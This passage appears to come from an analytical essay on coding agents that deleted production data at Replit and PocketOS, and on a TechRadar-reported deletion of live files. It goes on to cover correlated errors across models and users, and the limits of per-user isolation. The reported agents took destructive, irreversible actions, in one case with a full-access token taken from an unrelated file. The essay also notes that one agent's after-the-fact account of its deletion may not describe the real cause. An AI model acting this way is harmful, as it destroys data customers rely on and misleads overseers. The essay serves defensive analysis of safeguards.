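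Replit did not separate development from production. It used a single database both for trying things out and for the live data that customers depend on, which Lemkin had not realised. SaaStr notes that the incident could have been far worse if database access had leaked between customers. Isolation between users helped somewhat, since only one customer lost data, but the agent could still delete everything in that customer's database.

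Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025), and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy.

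The one remaining route to the live data is publication. When a user publishes a new version of an application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who relies on the agent's mistaken account of a change could still approve a harmful one.

### A test system that shared a password with the real one

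PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had a separate test system when an agent deleted its production data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the test system when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

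It did this with an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The volume contained the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume, so the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

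When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That answer is also model output, written after the event, so it may not describe the real cause, although it fits the sequence of events.

Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company recovered everything from offsite copies that it keeps for disasters such as a data-centre failure. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Crane complains that every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that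 the agent's token was valid for the deletion.

### Separating environments instead of users

In both cases, the test data and the live data belonged to the same customer. Per-user isolation limits an agent to R(u), the reach of its own user's account, which includes the live database. Separating environments draws a line inside the account:

R(u) = R_test(u) ∪ R_live(u)

If the agent has credentials only for R_test(u), a mistaken deletion destroys only sample data. Restricting credentials this way works even when nobody knows why the agent made the mistake. PocketOS had two environments but left a credential for R_live(u) where the agent could find it.

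The separation has to exist in the file system as well as in the instructions. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the stored history the developer could have used to restore them. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less certain than the other two.

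Backups limit the loss to whatever the user has added since the last surviving copy. PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of bookings until the offsite copies turned up. A backup doesn't protect against a command that can also delete the backup. A delayed deletion, often called a soft delete, hides the data at once but removes it only after a fixed period. It protects against quick mistakes if someone notices them before the period ends.

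These measures work well for deletions because a missing database is obvious. Suppose Anna's assistant misreads Marek's contract and changes his payment term in her records from 30 days to 60. Nothing breaks, so the nightly backup copies the wrong figure, and after a few weeks every backup may contain it. If the assistant then emails Marek a promise based on that figure, restoring the records cannot retract it. An application can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, but Anna would have to spot the error in that time.

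### A thousand users, one wrong answer

Isolated users normally share a model, so they also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask a model the same set of questions, and 5% of its answers are wrong. If the errors were independent, about 50 customers would get a wrong answer to each question. If the model always gave every customer the same answer, all 1,000 would get a wrong answer to 5% of the questions and a correct answer to the rest. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a single error can affect every customer, for example by causing 1,000 firms to miss the same tax deadline.

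*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing. The 15 samples are much like the answers 15 isolated users would get to an identical question. Real users word their questions differently and attach different documents, so their answers should vary more. A misreading of Anna's contract will usually reach only Anna, because nobody else's assistant has the contract. Errors about public facts are more likely to reach everyone.

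Shared errors also make comparing answers less useful, just as a second filter adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. If Ben's assistant always makes the same mistakes as Anna's, his matching answer is no evidence that hers is correct.

Giving users different models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the correlation r, their average is as good as that of

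n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For the three models this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

A vote among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this agreement because they offer few wrong answers to choose from.

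Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more on the questions they got wrong. They make fewer errors, but may share a larger proportion of them. Attackers exploit repeated errors when they register package names that models often invent.

### False notes that stay with one user

Separate memories limit how far a false statement can spread. If Anna's assistant saves the wrong payment term as a note, it may repeat the error in every later letter to Marek, but Ben's assistant will never read the note. In a pooled memory, the same note could mislead other users even if no attacker planted it.

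The benefit of isolation is small, because it contains only errors that an assistant has stored. Isolation also confines corrections to one account. If Anna finds and deletes a false note about a public fact, other customers whose assistants saved the same falsehood still have to find it for themselves, unless the provider collects corrections and checks them centrally.

### What defenders of isolation can reply

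Defenders can reply that isolation was never meant to establish truth. Deloitte's private cloud, for example, was there to keep client material confidential. This is a fair answer to critics who call isolation useless because it doesn't stop hallucinations, but it doesn't justify advertising separate sandboxes as a safeguard against false output in general.

The reply relies on validation to catch false output, which is easier for some errors than for others. Before a deletion, ordinary code can check with the hosting service whether a live application uses the volume, and refuse if it does, without relying on the agent. Replit's own systems also held a definite answer to Lemkin's question about the rollback. An airline can use software to compare a chatbot's promise with the airline's published policy, but the software may misread either one.

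Before a letter to Marek goes out, a person or a program has to compare the draft with the contract and any later agreement. Anna's permissions can't replace that comparison, because they allow her assistant to send the letter whether the term in it is correct or false.
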